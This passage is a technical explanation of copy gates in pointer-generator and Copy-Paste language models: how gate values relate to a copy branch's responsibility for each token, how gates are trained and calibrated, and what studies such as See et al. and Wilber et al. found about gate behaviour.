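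The rule also assumes that the copy branch can only repeat the word it points at. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, built a branch that can also edit the word, by adding a learned vector that represents a change, such as from a noun to a verb. When an article mentions the "closure" of schools, the branch can point at that word and output "closes". The pointing branch can therefore have a high responsibility for a word that is missing from the context.

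Another way to be certain is to sample in two stages and record which branch the software takes. The record has to include the sink as well as the copy token. In Godey and Artzi's smallest full-attention model, the copy token had an average probability of 0.21, but the effective gate averaged 0.09 because the sink sent the rest back to the vocabulary distribution. Counting every copy token as a copied word would therefore overstate copying by a factor of more than two.

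Such a record is certain, but it partly reflects chance. In the opening example, if the software printed "Paris" many times from the same context, copying would account for about 28% of the occasions and the vocabulary branch for the rest. Only the random draw would differ between them. The record correctly identifies which branch produced one particular "Paris", while r describes the model's tendency to produce the word by copying. For attribution, r is usually more informative, because a user who wants to know whether an answer depends on a document has little interest in the result of a random draw.

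Software never samples a branch if it always picks the most probable token, or if it mixes the two distributions before sampling. In both cases, there is no fact about which branch produced the token, so only the responsibility can be reported.

### Repeated words and ambiguous positions

A copy branch also gives weights to positions, which seem to offer something better than a yes or no about copying, namely the place in the document that the word came from. The gate's problem recurs here, since the model computes the position weights before the token is known. Much of the weight may lie on positions that hold other words, and these positions become irrelevant once the model has printed "Paris". The share of the word's probability that came from position i, if that position holds the word, is

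r_i = λ · a_i / P(w)

where a_i is the weight on the position. These shares add up to r.

Suppose "Paris" occurs three times in the context, with weights of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, which add up to the 0.1 in the opening example. With λ = 0.7 and P(w) = 0.25, the three positions supplied 11.2%, 8.4% and 8.4% of the word's probability. If the model did copy, the positions have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being the source, so no single mention is more likely than not to be the source.

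Adding up the shares for each document sometimes helps. If the first two mentions are in one document and the third is in another, the first document has 70% of the copied share. A developer who reports only the position with the highest weight loses this information and can name the wrong document. If the first mention were alone in its document and the other two were together in a second, the position with the highest weight would be in the first document, but 60% of the copied share would come from the second.

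See and colleagues found that their model often split its attention across several occurrences of a word it was copying, and they gave this as a reason for adding the weights. The sum improves the prediction, but the individual weights can't be recovered from the final probability, so a system meant for attribution has to store them.

In the same work on editing pointers, Shen measured how much it helps to take the summary word into account. Annotators marked which source word, if any, each word of 100 short news summaries corresponded to. Before the summary word was known, the pointer-generator's highest-weighted position agreed with the annotators 43.5% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule once the word was known raised this to 51.2%. For the editing pointer, the same step raised agreement from 53.3% to 62.8%. The correction takes very little computation and is clearly worth making, but even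 the editing pointer still disagreed with the annotators in more than a third of cases. Some of the pointer-generator's error was unavoidable because its pointer can only repeat source words, while annotators could match "closes" with "closure".

Agreement with annotators is also a corroborative standard. It measures whether a reader would accept the position as a match for the word, and that position may not be the one that influenced the model. When two passages state the same fact in the same words, a reader would accept either. If the model divides its weight evenly between them, the weights may accurately reflect its computation, and the word would then have no single true source.

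Even when one position has all the pointer's weight, the relevant fact may come from elsewhere in the text. In a Copy-Paste model, the pointer compares the current state with a key for each position, and the backbone computes each key using all the text before that position. Suppose one passage explains that a treaty was signed in Paris, and a later passage mentions Paris only as the home of a museum. The key for the later "Paris" may contain information about the treaty, which could lead the pointer to choose it. The model would then copy the token from the second passage even though the relevant fact is in the first.

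### A generated word can still come from the document

Even if none of these difficulties arises and we know for certain that the vocabulary branch produced a word, the word may not have come from parametric knowledge. "Generated" describes only the last step of the computation, and by then the network has already processed the context.

The pointer-generator's vocabulary branch, for example, takes the attention-weighted average of the source as a separate input, so the words it generates can still depend on the source. See and colleagues give the example of a football report, where a model may produce "beat" because it attends to "victorious" and "win". Similarly, "defeated" in the tennis summary was certainly generated, since it is not in the article, but the article does describe Murray "defeating" Thiem. The model had to supply the form of the word but could take the result of the match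 from the article.

Transformers have no separate input of this kind, but their attention layers can retrieve an exact word as well as a meaning before either branch runs. Some attention heads in Godey and Artzi's backbones still copy this way.

The false document about France shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Suppose a model has read that the capital of France is Tokyo, and its backbone has already retrieved that answer. The vocabulary distribution might then give "Tokyo" 0.9. If the copy distribution gives it 1 and the gate is 0.1, the final probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91, and the responsibility of the copy branch is 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11. This correctly describes the branches, since the vocabulary branch supplied 89% of the probability. But it would be wrong to infer that the model mostly relied on its training, because without the document it would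 almost certainly have answered "Paris".

Preventing the backbone from reading the documents removes much of this problem. In Godey and Artzi's test of this kind, if the vocabulary branch produces the first token of an answer, that token can't have come from a document. The source of later tokens is less clear, because the backbone can read what the model has already written. If the copy branch takes "Marie" from a document and the vocabulary branch continues with "Curie", the surname may come from training, but the model probably would not have produced it without the copied first name.

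## How the gate is trained and calibrated

Many different gates can produce the same next-token probabilities, so the gate that a model ends up with depends on how its developers trained it. Most developers train the whole model to minimize a single loss, −log P(w), which is small when the model gives a high probability to w, the next word in the training text. Some developers also label which words in the training text count as copied. Neither method uses a record of where the model's own words come from, so anyone who wants to treat the gate as evidence of a source has to test it separately.

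### Training on the next word alone

Suppose the network computes a number z and a sigmoid turns it into the gate, so that λ = σ(z). Training changes the network's weights in the direction that raises log P(w), and the derivative of log P(w) with respect to z shows which way the gate will move. The derivative of the sigmoid is λ(1 − λ), which gives

d log P(w)/dz = λ(1 − λ) · [P_copy(w) − P_vocab(w)] / P(w)

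The copy branch's responsibility for w is r = λP_copy(w)/P(w), and the vocabulary branch's share is 1 − r = (1 − λ)P_vocab(w)/P(w). Substituting both turns the right-hand side into (1 − λ)r − λ(1 − r), which simplifies to

d log P(w)/dz = r − λ

Each training step therefore moves the gate towards r, the copy branch's responsibility for the next word. The gate rises if the copy distribution gave that word more probability than the vocabulary distribution did, and falls if it gave less. In the earlier example of "Paris", with a gate of 0.7 and r = 0.28, the derivative is −0.42 and the gate falls. If the copy distribution had instead given the word a probability of 0.9 and the vocabulary distribution 0.3, r would be 0.875 and the gate would rise.

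The pointer-generator of See and colleagues uses its sigmoid to compute 1 − λ, so the derivative has the opposite sign, but training moves the gate in the same direction. In a Copy-Paste model, the derivative with respect to the copy token's score is the probability that the model drew the copy token, given that it output w, minus c. This derivative always has the same sign as r − λ.

An almost closed gate reopens mainly for words to which the vocabulary branch gives very low probability. At λ = 0.01, the derivative is only 0.02 for a word with a copy probability of 0.9 and a vocabulary probability of 0.3. It rises to 0.89 if the vocabulary probability is 0.001, as it might be for a rare name.

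The gate thus learns which branch predicts better, and the loss does not measure where the prediction actually came from. Suppose a document states that the capital of France is Paris, and the model also knows this from earlier training. If the copy branch gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and the vocabulary branch gives it 0.95, training raises the gate, although the model would have produced the word without the document. But if the backbone has already retrieved the word from the document, the vocabulary branch may give it the higher probability, and training then lowers the gate even though the word came from the document. The training text can't show the true source either, because a person wrote it, and that person's sources are not the sources of the model's prediction.

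Once training has converged, the derivatives for the constant term in z average to zero, so the average gate equals the average responsibility r over the training text. Logistic regression satisfies the same condition with the label in place of r. But here r is computed from the gate, so the training target depends partly on the model's own output.

### One design, two very different gates

The gate also depends on how well the copy branch learns to point, as an experiment by Godey and Artzi shows. They blocked the copy branch's corrections from reaching the backbone. The copy branch could still train its own query and key matrices, but it had to use vectors the backbone learned for the output layer. The architecture, training text and mixture formula stayed the same.

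The average probability of the copy token, c, fell from 0.210 to 0.046. The sink also took a smaller share, so the effective gate fell less steeply, from 0.091 to 0.036. The model's advantage over an ordinary one shrank from 0.031 to 0.008 nats per token, which leaves about a quarter of the gain. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

The blocked model's gate fell during training. After 250 steps, its copy token had an average probability of 0.18. After a billion tokens, its loss was 0.029 nats lower than the ordinary model's, but by five billion the difference had shrunk to about 0.010. Godey and Artzi suggest that the copy branch could at first exploit easy repetitions that the backbone represents only crudely early in training. This fits the r − λ rule, because as the vocabulary branch improved faster than the pointer, copying was the better predictor for fewer words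 and training lowered the gate.

The test used one run of each model at 135 million parameters, but a more than fourfold difference in c is hard to attribute to chance. The same architecture, trained on the same text, can therefore produce very different gates. The blocked model's attention layers can still read all of its context, so the difference in c does not show that the model relies on its context less than half as much.

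### Weights chosen after training

A developer can also add a copying component to an already trained model and then choose the component's weight. If the weight is a single constant λ, the algebra above still applies, so the best λ for a tuning text is the component's average responsibility on that text, if that value is strictly between 0 and 1.

The weight on a neural cache can be a misleading measure of how much a model copies. In Godey and Artzi's comparison, the best cache weight was 0.002 or less. Adding the cache left perplexity at 9.17 for the full-attention model and lowered it only from 9.65 to 9.63 for the sliding-window model, while the Copy-Paste versions reached 9.06 and 9.24. The small weight means that the cache added almost nothing to what attention already supplied, not that the model took only 0.2% of its words from the context.

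Nearest-neighbour language models use a similar mixture but retrieve from a stored collection of text, often the training data. For each position in the text, the collection holds a vector and the word that followed. The system finds the stored vectors closest to the current one, builds a distribution from the words that followed them, and mixes it, with weight λ, into the model's own distribution. *Regularized Training of Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) explains that developers can tune λ on validation data without retraining the model. A high λ indicates that the source is the stored collection rather than a document in the prompt.

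A constant weight treats a close match and a poor one alike. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) instead sorts predictions into buckets by how similar the retrieved text is to the current text, and tunes a separate λ for each bucket. Each weight then approximates the average responsibility within its bucket. For translation, *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) calculates the weight directly from the distance d to the closest stored example:

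λ = max(0, 1 − d/τ)

where τ is a constant. If τ = 10, a distance of 2 gives a weight of 0.8, and any distance of 10 or more switches retrieval off. This needs no further training, but nothing in it ties λ to responsibility. The weight measures how good the match is, and a good match may supply a word that the model already predicted confidently.

*kNN-Adapter* (2023) goes further and can give each word in the vocabulary its own weight, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. At a single step the weight might be 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Lyon", so there is no longer one gate to read. Responsibility still works, because the rescaling affects both branches equally:

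r = λ_w · P_kNN(w) / [λ_w · P_kNN(w) + (1 − λ_w) · P_LM(w)]

where λ_w is the word's own weight, P_kNN is the retrieved distribution and P_LM is the model's.

### Labelling which words to copy

To train a supervised gate, the developer labels each word in the training text y = 1 for copied or y = 0 for generated. The gate's part of the loss is −log λ for a copied word and −log(1 − λ) for a generated one. The same derivation then gives y − λ in place of r − λ, so the gate learns to predict the label, and the meaning of λ depends on the labelling rule.

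*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) trained a switch of this kind. The model outputs either a word from a list of common words or a position in the source. For a word labelled as copied from position i, the loss is −log(λ · a_i), where a_i is the weight on that position. For any other word, it is −log[(1 − λ) · P_vocab(w)]. Unlike in a mixture, only one branch contributes to the probability of each word.

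For news summaries, Gulcehre and colleagues labelled only rare words as copied. They replaced words that occurred fewer than five times with the unknown-word placeholder. When a placeholder in a summary stood for a word that also appeared in the article, they labelled it as copied from there. Common words that the article and summary shared counted as generated. This rule produced only 2.7 copied words per 100 training examples.

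They also tried an artificial task that shows how much such labels depend on convention. The model saw seven words from a vocabulary of 600 and had to output the least frequent of the seven. Every answer was in the input, so the model could have copied all of them, but the researchers assigned only the 60 rarest words to the pointer. This model had an error rate of 17.4%, against 48.2% for a model that generated every word. A low gate value for one of the other 540 words would show only that the researchers had chosen to have that word generated.

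Choi and colleagues added supervision to the pointer-generator. Their loss has three parts:

loss = −log P_vocab(w) − log P_copy(w) + gate loss

The second part applies only when w appears in the source. The gate loss is the one above, with two alternative rules for the labels:

- **Force-copy** labels a word as copied if it appears anywhere in the source.
- **Force-copy-unk** labels a word as copied only if it appears in the source and is missing from the vocabulary.

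An option in the OpenNMT translation toolkit also forces copying, but in a different way. According to *Source code for onmt.modules.copy_generator*, when the option is on and the target word is in the source, the loss contains only the copy branch's probability, so the vocabulary branch isn't trained on that word. Choi and colleagues instead train the vocabulary branch on every word, because a gate between 0 and 1 always lets some of that branch's predictions through.

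They compared these methods on RotoWire, a collection of basketball statistics paired with game reports by professional writers. Software extracted facts from each generated report and checked them against the statistics. In the table, content selection precision is the share of extracted facts that the human report also mentions, and BLEU measures overlap in wording with the human report.

| Training of the gate | Precision of stated facts (%) | Correct facts per report | Content selection precision (%) | BLEU |
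|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only (pointer-generator) | 87.14 | 20.98 | 40.53 | 16.3 |
| OpenNMT's forced copying | 89.31 | 22.07 | 36.88 | 16.6 |
| Force-copy | 93.27 | 24.28 | 34.34 | 15.8 |
| Force-copy-unk | 95.40 | 27.37 | 30.65 | 14.2 |

Factual precision rose by about eight points from the first row to the last, nearly reaching the 96.11% that the software measured for the human reports. Content selection precision fell by about ten points and BLEU by about two. The supervised models stated more facts, and most of the extra ones were true, but the human writers had left them out. The models still covered about the same share of the human writers' facts.

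Force-copy-unk avoided this trade-off on a similar collection of baseball reports. It raised factual precision from 79.12% to 84.50%, and slightly raised content selection precision and BLEU. On news summaries, however, people who compared the two supervised models on 50 articles preferred force-copy for factual consistency in 28.7% of judgements and force-copy-unk in 2.0%, with the rest ties.

Force-copy-unk, the most accurate model on RotoWire, has the least informative gate. The numbers in the reports were all in the vocabulary, so its training labels marked them as generated, and the gate value did not exceed 0.5 for any number Choi and colleagues checked. They attribute the model's accuracy to the second part of the loss, which trains attention to find the matching entry in the table. The vocabulary branch also receives information from the table through attention, so it can reproduce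 the entry even when the gate value is low.

Average gate values on news summaries follow the labels closely. Force-copy labels 83% of the words in that collection as copied, and its average gate on the test articles was 0.848. Only 1.9% of the words in the human test summaries were outside the vocabulary, and the average gate for force-copy-unk was 0.018. Reducing the vocabulary from 50,000 words to 25,000 would raise that 1.9% to 3.5%, so force-copy-unk can label the same word in the same article as generated or copied depending on vocabulary size. With a modern vocabulary of word pieces, it would label almost nothing as copied.

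### Why the labels are often wrong

Force-copy training assumes that every output word found in the source was copied from it. Shen lists several systems trained on this assumption to avoid treating the branch as a hidden variable. Choi and colleagues say that correct labels for every word would be better but rarely exist.

A hand check of 20 RotoWire reports suggests how often the assumption could fail. In *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2018) found 61.2% of the reports' facts directly in the statistics and could infer another 11.7% from them. The other 27.1%, on matters such as injuries, league rankings and schedules, had no support in the statistics.

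Unsupported facts can produce false copy labels. Suppose a writer says a team has won 3 games in a row, and a player in the latest game had 3 assists. Force-copy would label the "3" as copied, although the statistics contain nothing about the winning streak. Such coincidences are probably common because tables of basketball statistics contain many small numbers.

Inferred facts produce the opposite error. In an example from Nie and colleagues, a headline says that the Hawks "edges" the Heat 95–94. The verb "edges" is inferred from the narrow margin and isn't in the table, so force-copy would label it as generated. In the basketball headlines that Nie and colleagues collected, 29.1% of facts were inferred in this way. These percentages are rough because each comes from only 20 texts.

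Labels can still make the gate a more reliable indicator of which branch produced a word. If a model learns to send every word that appears in both the document and the output through the copy branch, a high gate value will usually accompany a high responsibility for that branch. But the model might have produced the same word without the document, so the label doesn't establish that the document made a difference.

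### Two meanings of calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. To apply this to a gate, we have to decide which outcome the gate is supposed to predict, and there are two candidates.

One possible target for calibrating the gate λ is the model's own responsibility r. The gate is calibrated to r if, for example, the responsibility for the words that came next averages about 0.7 over all the steps where λ is near 0.7. Training on the next word makes λ and r match on average over the training text, but not necessarily at each gate value. When the model samples text, they match on average at each step even without training, because λ is the average of r over all the words the model might print. This calibration is not guaranteed if the software always picks the most probable word. It is also not guaranteed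 for a supervised gate on human-written text, because training has matched the gate to labels rather than to r.

Testing whether the gate agrees with the responsibility checks only that the model is internally consistent. A model that never copies and a model that copies every word it can would both pass, even if their predictions were identical.

The other candidate is each token's source as an experimenter knows it. By this standard, a score of 0.7 is calibrated if about 70% of the tokens with that score depended on the context, meaning the model would not have produced them without it. The best score to test is r, because unlike λ it takes the printed word into account. Training does not enforce this kind of agreement, but it is the kind that matters to someone who wants to know whether an answer came from a document.

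### Testing a gate against known sources

The test needs answers whose source is known in advance. For half the questions, the experimenter plants an invented fact in a document, such as the opening year of a bridge that doesn't exist. The model cannot have learned the fact, so a correct answer must come from the context. For the other half, the experimenter asks about a fact the model gets right without a document, and withholds that fact from the document provided. The labels in AttriWiki, a set of examples for models without a gate, also come from withheld facts.

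In the withheld half, the document should still mention the answer word, but in some other role. If the word appears nowhere in the context, the copy branch gives it zero probability, so r is 0 and the test is too easy. For a question about the capital of France, the document might describe a museum that moved to Paris in 1990. A pointer could then copy "Paris" from a sentence unrelated to the question.

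The experimenter records r for the first token of each correct answer, groups the answers by r, and counts how many in each group came from a planted fact. The reliability table below shows these counts, using invented numbers for 500 planted and 500 withheld facts.

| Range of r | Answers | Average r | Answers from the document | Observed share | r after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.08 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
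| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 110 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.94 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In this imaginary model, r is informative but overconfident at both ends. A quarter of the answers with the lowest scores came from the document, perhaps because the backbone had retrieved them before either branch ran. Among the answers with the highest scores, a quarter came from training, and the pointer only found a place where the word occurred in the document. The average gap between r and the observed share of answers that came from the document, weighted by the number of answers, is about 16 percentage points.

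A simple correction stretches or shrinks the scores and shifts them up or down. If q is the corrected score, then

log[q/(1 − q)] = a · log[r/(1 − r)] + b

With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula leaves the scores unchanged. Fitting it to the table by logistic regression gives a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 0.23. This pulls extreme scores towards the middle and reduces the average gap to about 6 points, as the last column shows. A fair measure of the improvement would use answers left out of the fit. The correction should apply only to the score that users see, because changing λ inside the model would change what it writes.

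A correction adds no information about the source, so answers with the same r get the same corrected score whether or not they came from the document. If r had no relation to the source at all, the fit would give a = 0 and assign every answer a score of 0.5. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which answers came from the document.

The corrected scores also depend on the share of test answers that come from the document. That share is 50% here, but it might be 90% in a retrieval system. In the fourth row, the odds that an answer came from the document are 110 to 40, or 2.75 to 1. If r is distributed the same way within each kind of answer, raising the overall share from 50% to 90% multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the row's share from 73% to 96%. Lowering the overall share to 10% reduces the row's share to 23%.

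The test also leaves out the common case in which the document and the model's training both supply the same fact, because neither label is right for it. The table therefore does not show how r behaves in that case.

No published study appears to have tested a copy gate in this way, though a paper on another subject could include such a test. The closest result comes from Choi and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of numbers in generated RotoWire reports. When the pointer-generator's gate was above 0.5, 80.4% of the numbers were correct, compared with 77.6% when it was below. For force-copy, the figures were 82.5% and 78.0%. The differences are small, and the comparison is corroborative. It tests whether the statistics support a number, and a number can be correct whichever source it came from.

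Zhang and colleagues use the word "calibration" for the small learned correction in their system for exact copying. The correction adjusts a margin, which is the model's score for the next word of the source minus its score for the best alternative. Most copying errors occur where the margin is close to zero, so the correction raises the margin inside the requested passage and lowers it after the passage ends. Without the correction, the system copied about as accurately as the unmodified models. The correction improves decisions about when to stop copying, but it does not turn the margin into a probability that a word came from the source. The experiment also shows that labels for training a correction are easy to get when the task determines what the model should copy.

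### When the text changes

A gate calibrated on one kind of text may not stay calibrated on another. During training, the pointer-generator predicts each word of a human summary from the human words before it, but in use it predicts each word from its own earlier output. See and colleagues report that p_gen averaged about 0.30 early in training and about 0.53 by the end, but only 0.17 on test articles. The gate, which is 1 − p_gen, therefore averaged about 0.47 at the end of training and 0.83 on test articles.

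See and colleagues think the model probably copies more at test time because it no longer has word-by-word guidance from the human summary. Human writers often depart from the article's wording, and after each departure, copying the next word from the article may be less likely to be correct. Without this guidance, the model can keep following the article. It copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

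A model that copies more should have a higher gate, so the jump alone doesn't show that the gate differs from responsibility. But a correction fitted on human-written summaries would be based mostly on gate values unlike those that occur in use. The planted and withheld facts should therefore appear in text that the model writes itself, with the same decoding method that users will get.

Document length also affects the gate. Godey and Artzi ran their largest models on documents of 16,000 tokens, four times as long as the training texts. The probability of the copy token rose with position and the share that went to the sink fell, so the effective gate was higher late in a document than near the start. Some of the rise may reflect a real increase in copying, because a longer context contains more text to copy, but it also contains more accidental matches for words the model could predict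 without copying. A reliability table for short documents can't separate these two effects, so a developer whose users upload long documents would need to repeat the test at that length.

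## What trained gates do in practice

Several studies have recorded gate values while trained models generated text. They found that gates tend to favour copying for names, numbers and quotations, which is encouraging for attribution because a faithful summary has to reproduce these exactly. Gate values also vary with punctuation, grammar and the certainty of each branch's next-word prediction, and in some models these effects are larger.

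### One design, two collections of news

The most detailed of these studies, *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) by Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, compares two pointer-generators. One is the model that See and colleagues released, trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with summaries of several sentences. The other uses the same code but was trained on XSum, where the summary is the first sentence of a news article and the source is the rest of the article. XSum summaries are harder to copy from the source than the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which reuse much of the articles' wording.

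Wilber and colleagues had each model summarize its test articles and recorded p_gen (1 − λ) for every word. On average, p_gen was 0.204 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.828 on XSum, so the gate, λ, averaged about 0.80 and 0.17 respectively. The two models had the same design, except that the XSum model lacked a mechanism against repetition. Both also used attention over the whole article, so the XSum model may have drawn on the article more than its low gate suggests.

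The XSum model did copy in some places where one would hope it would. In one summary, the gate opened to copying for "smiler", the name of a rollercoaster, and at the start of a quotation. The model mostly generated the rest, including a false claim that firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article describes the rescue as over. Wilber and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a stock phrase from other news stories. If they are right, these words came from training, and a high p_gen would have been a fair warning of that.

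### Certainty and grammar

See and colleagues observed that p_gen is highest at points of uncertainty, such as the start of a sentence, the join between two copied fragments, or a full stop that cuts a copied sentence short. Wilber and colleagues tested this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A branch's entropy is 0 when it puts all its probability on one word and highest when it spreads its probability evenly.

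The correlation between p_gen and the entropy of the vocabulary branch was −0.47 on CNN/Daily Mail and −0.55 on XSum, so the models generated more when the vocabulary branch's prediction was more certain. The correlation with the entropy of the copy branch was 0.12 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.54 on XSum. The original observation therefore holds only for uncertainty about what to copy. Even that link is weak in the CNN/Daily Mail model, the one See and colleagues were describing, where it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in p_gen.

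Training should produce roughly this pattern, because it favours the branch that predicts better. But a confident prediction from the vocabulary branch doesn't show where the word came from. The branch may assign high probability to "States" after "United" because of its training, and to a footballer's surname because attention has just retrieved it from the article.

Wilber and colleagues then fitted linear models that predict p_gen from different kinds of information. The table gives the share of the variation in p_gen that each kind explains.

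| Information used to predict p_gen | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the two branches | 27.4% | 47.6% |
| Entropy of three separate language models | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| The word's place in the grammatical structure of the sentence | 20.4% | 4.9% |
| The word's part of speech | 59.3% | 23.0% |
| All of these | 64.8% | 54.7% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, a word's part-of-speech tag predicts p_gen better than the certainty of the two branches does. p_gen also tends to be higher when there is a larger grammatical boundary between a word and the one before it, and lower for words deep inside a phrase. This is consistent with a model that copies whole phrases and generates the words and punctuation that join them. On XSum, where the model copies few phrases, grammatical structure explains almost none of the variation in p_gen, and the certainty of the branches explains the most.

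The gate also favours copying names and numbers. With the other information held fixed, a dollar sign lowers the predicted p_gen on CNN/Daily Mail by 0.130, a singular proper noun by 0.111 and a number by 0.088. Punctuation has a larger effect in the opposite direction, with a comma raising the prediction by 0.269 and a sentence-ending mark by 0.636. The difference in size may be partly because p_gen has little room to fall. Excluding sentence-ending marks, it averages only about 0.17, so this model mostly copies, and copies names slightly more.

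### Mostly full stops

Sentence-ending punctuation makes up 5% of the tokens in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and has an average p_gen of 0.915. It accounts for 92.1% of all tokens with a p_gen above 0.95. If a developer highlighted every token above 0.95 to warn readers about words that may not come from the article, the highlights would mostly fall on full stops and similar marks, which carry no information that a reader would want to trace.

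Averaging p_gen over a whole summary doesn't avoid the problem. These marks account for 22.1% of the total p_gen in the test summaries. A summary with short sentences would therefore look more original than one with long sentences, even if the model had copied both from the article.

Many of the full stops were not original either. Wilber and colleagues took every run of five tokens that ended with a full stop and checked whether the same run appeared in the article. It did for 52% of the runs in the model's summaries, compared with 12% in the human summaries, so about half the time the vocabulary branch supplied a full stop where the article had one after the same four tokens. Similarly, when p_gen was high, the model often produced the next word of a phrase it was already copying. This is possible because the vocabulary branch can assign that word a high probability too. Wilber and colleagues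 conclude that a high p_gen allows the model to write something new, but that the model rarely does.

Repeated words may make p_gen misleading. In a summary of an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling, the words "has", "managed" and "sterling" received a relatively high p_gen while the copy branch was uncertain. All three occur several times in the article. Wilber and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary branch may break ties when the copy branch is split between possible continuations. If so, a name that the article repeats could get a higher p_gen than one it mentions once, even though the repeated name has more support in the source.

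### Turning the copy branch down

All of this evidence is correlational, but Wilber and colleagues also intervened on the gate. They chose a minimum value, p_min, and at each step replaced p_gen with

p_min + (1 − p_min) · p_gen

This multiplies the gate λ by 1 − p_min, so with p_min = 0.75 copying keeps a quarter of its usual weight. Only the CNN/Daily Mail model received this change, since the XSum model already generated rather than copied most of the time.

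The article about Sterling reports that he is 20, is not ready to sign a new contract with Liverpool, and has managed six goals this season. The summary changed as follows.

| p_min | Weight left on copying | Content of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of it | Sterling is not ready to sign; he has managed six goals, one fewer than Jon Walters of Stoke |
| 0.25 or 0.5 | Three quarters or half | Sterling is not ready to sign; the same sentence about six goals appears twice |
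| 0.75 | A quarter | "Deal" replaces "contract"; the 20-year-old has six Premier League goals, and in the next sentence three goals |
| 1 | None | Manchester United play Manchester City on Saturday; a striker has four league goals; a 19-year-old has three; readers should click for more news |

Halving the gate, which sets the weight on copying, hardly changed the wording, and the model still reproduced phrases from the article. The same copied sentence can therefore appear with a gate of 0.4 or 0.8, so the size of the gate is a poor measure of how closely the words follow the source.

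With the copy branch removed altogether, the summary was still about football, presumably because the vocabulary branch still attends to the article, but the player's name, age and number of goals were missing or wrong. Two other articles had similar results. The summary of a piece about an 18-year-old fashion model described an unnamed 33-year-old who "has been dating for three years".

This experiment is the closest any of these studies comes to contributive evidence. It suggests that in this model the specific facts reached the summary mainly through the copy branch. The vocabulary branch was never trained to write a summary alone, which may partly explain its failure. However, the model that See and colleagues trained without a pointer made the same kind of mistake when it summarized Andy Murray's win over Dominic Thiem, getting the score wrong and naming a different opponent. The experiment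 also changed every step at once, which is a more serious limitation for attribution. It shows that the model needed its copy branch, but it does not show that the value of p_gen on a particular word reveals whether that word needed the branch.

### Names, numbers and less obvious words

Merity and colleagues found the same mixture in an earlier, less systematic analysis of a gate. They examined predictions for which their model relied mainly on the pointer. Many were rare names, such as "Rosenthal", which occurs 3 times in the training text, and "Seidman", which occurs 23 times. But the pointer also had a large weight for units such as tons and kilograms, and for "millions" and "billions". For common verbs such as "said", the model sometimes combined the pointer and the vocabulary.

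An ordinary output layer can easily produce "tons". But Merity and colleagues point out that financial news is full of phrases like "increased from N tons to N tons", where the last unit mentioned is a very good guess for the next one. Favouring copying here helps predict the next word, but it would be odd to say that the writer's second "tons" came from the first. Merity and colleagues looked only at cases in which the pointer dominated, so their examples don't show how often it was used for each kind of word.

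Translation between related languages looks like a better test, because the words a model ought to copy are easy to identify. Spanish and Catalan, for instance, share many words and parts of words. In *Pointer-Generator Networks for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Bafna, Koehn and Yarowsky (2024) added a sigmoid gate and a copy branch to transformer translation models for six language pairs, three of them closely related: Hindi and Bhojpuri, Spanish and Catalan, and French and Occitan. They used small training sets of 5,000 to 60,000 sentences, and expected copying to help most for related languages, small training sets and sentences with many shared word pieces.

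None of these expectations held. Most settings improved slightly, typically by less than one BLEU point, but related languages gained no more than distant ones. On the 500 test sentences with the most shared pieces, where a pointer should have been most useful, the models with a copy branch scored about one point lower on average. Most of that drop came from Hindi and Bhojpuri, for which the available data is poor and many sentence pairs are not real translations.

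Bafna and colleagues found relatively high gate values for shared word pieces, numerals and proper nouns, but also for pieces that seemed random, such as the Catalan word "vull" ("I want") as a translation of the Spanish "quiero". Since "vull" is not in the Spanish sentence, the copy branch's responsibility for it is 0 however high the gate is. They also found no relationship between the gate and the entropy of the attention weights used for copying, whereas Wilber and colleagues found a clear one on XSum. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the copy branch's behavior is hard to interpret, which may account for the small gains.

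They also trained a model to translate Hindi into Hindi, so that the correct output was always identical to the input. This was meant to remove the effects of bad translations and awkward word pieces. The model scored 74 BLEU, which means it reproduced most of the text, but its gate was close to zero. The model had nowhere to get the sentence except the input, so reading the gate as a record of sources would wrongly suggest that it had taken almost nothing from there.

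Bafna and colleagues caution that this case is unusual, because a model that always copies has no need to distinguish copying from generating. The mathematics of training supports them. When both branches give the next word the same probability, the responsibility equals the gate, so the gradient on the gate is zero. But a perfect copier would have scored 100, so the pointer could in principle have improved the output, and the model still did not learn to use it. The result is the clearest counterexample to the idea that copied text must pass through a copy branch. It also limits what we can infer from the football article, because a transformer may not depend on its pointer for facts as the 2017 recurrent model did.

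### Gates in Copy-Paste models

Godey and Artzi provide the only detailed gate statistics for a modern design trained from the start on ordinary web text. The average effective gate in their smallest full-attention model is only 0.09, although about 60% of tokens repeat earlier ones. If the average responsibility is also about 0.09, as it should be in a well-trained model, the copy branch supplied roughly 0.09/0.6, or 15%, of the probability of a typical repeated token. The vocabulary branch supplied the other 85%, even though all of these tokens could have been copied.

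How much a model copies also depends on how far back its backbone can attend. The largest full-attention models, and hybrids that combine full-attention and sliding-window layers, gave most tokens a low copy probability. The sliding-window model, whose layers attend only to the last 256 tokens, had a more even spread of values and relied on the pointer the most. All three types of model were trained on the same text, so these differences reflect what each network needed the pointer for, not where the information was.

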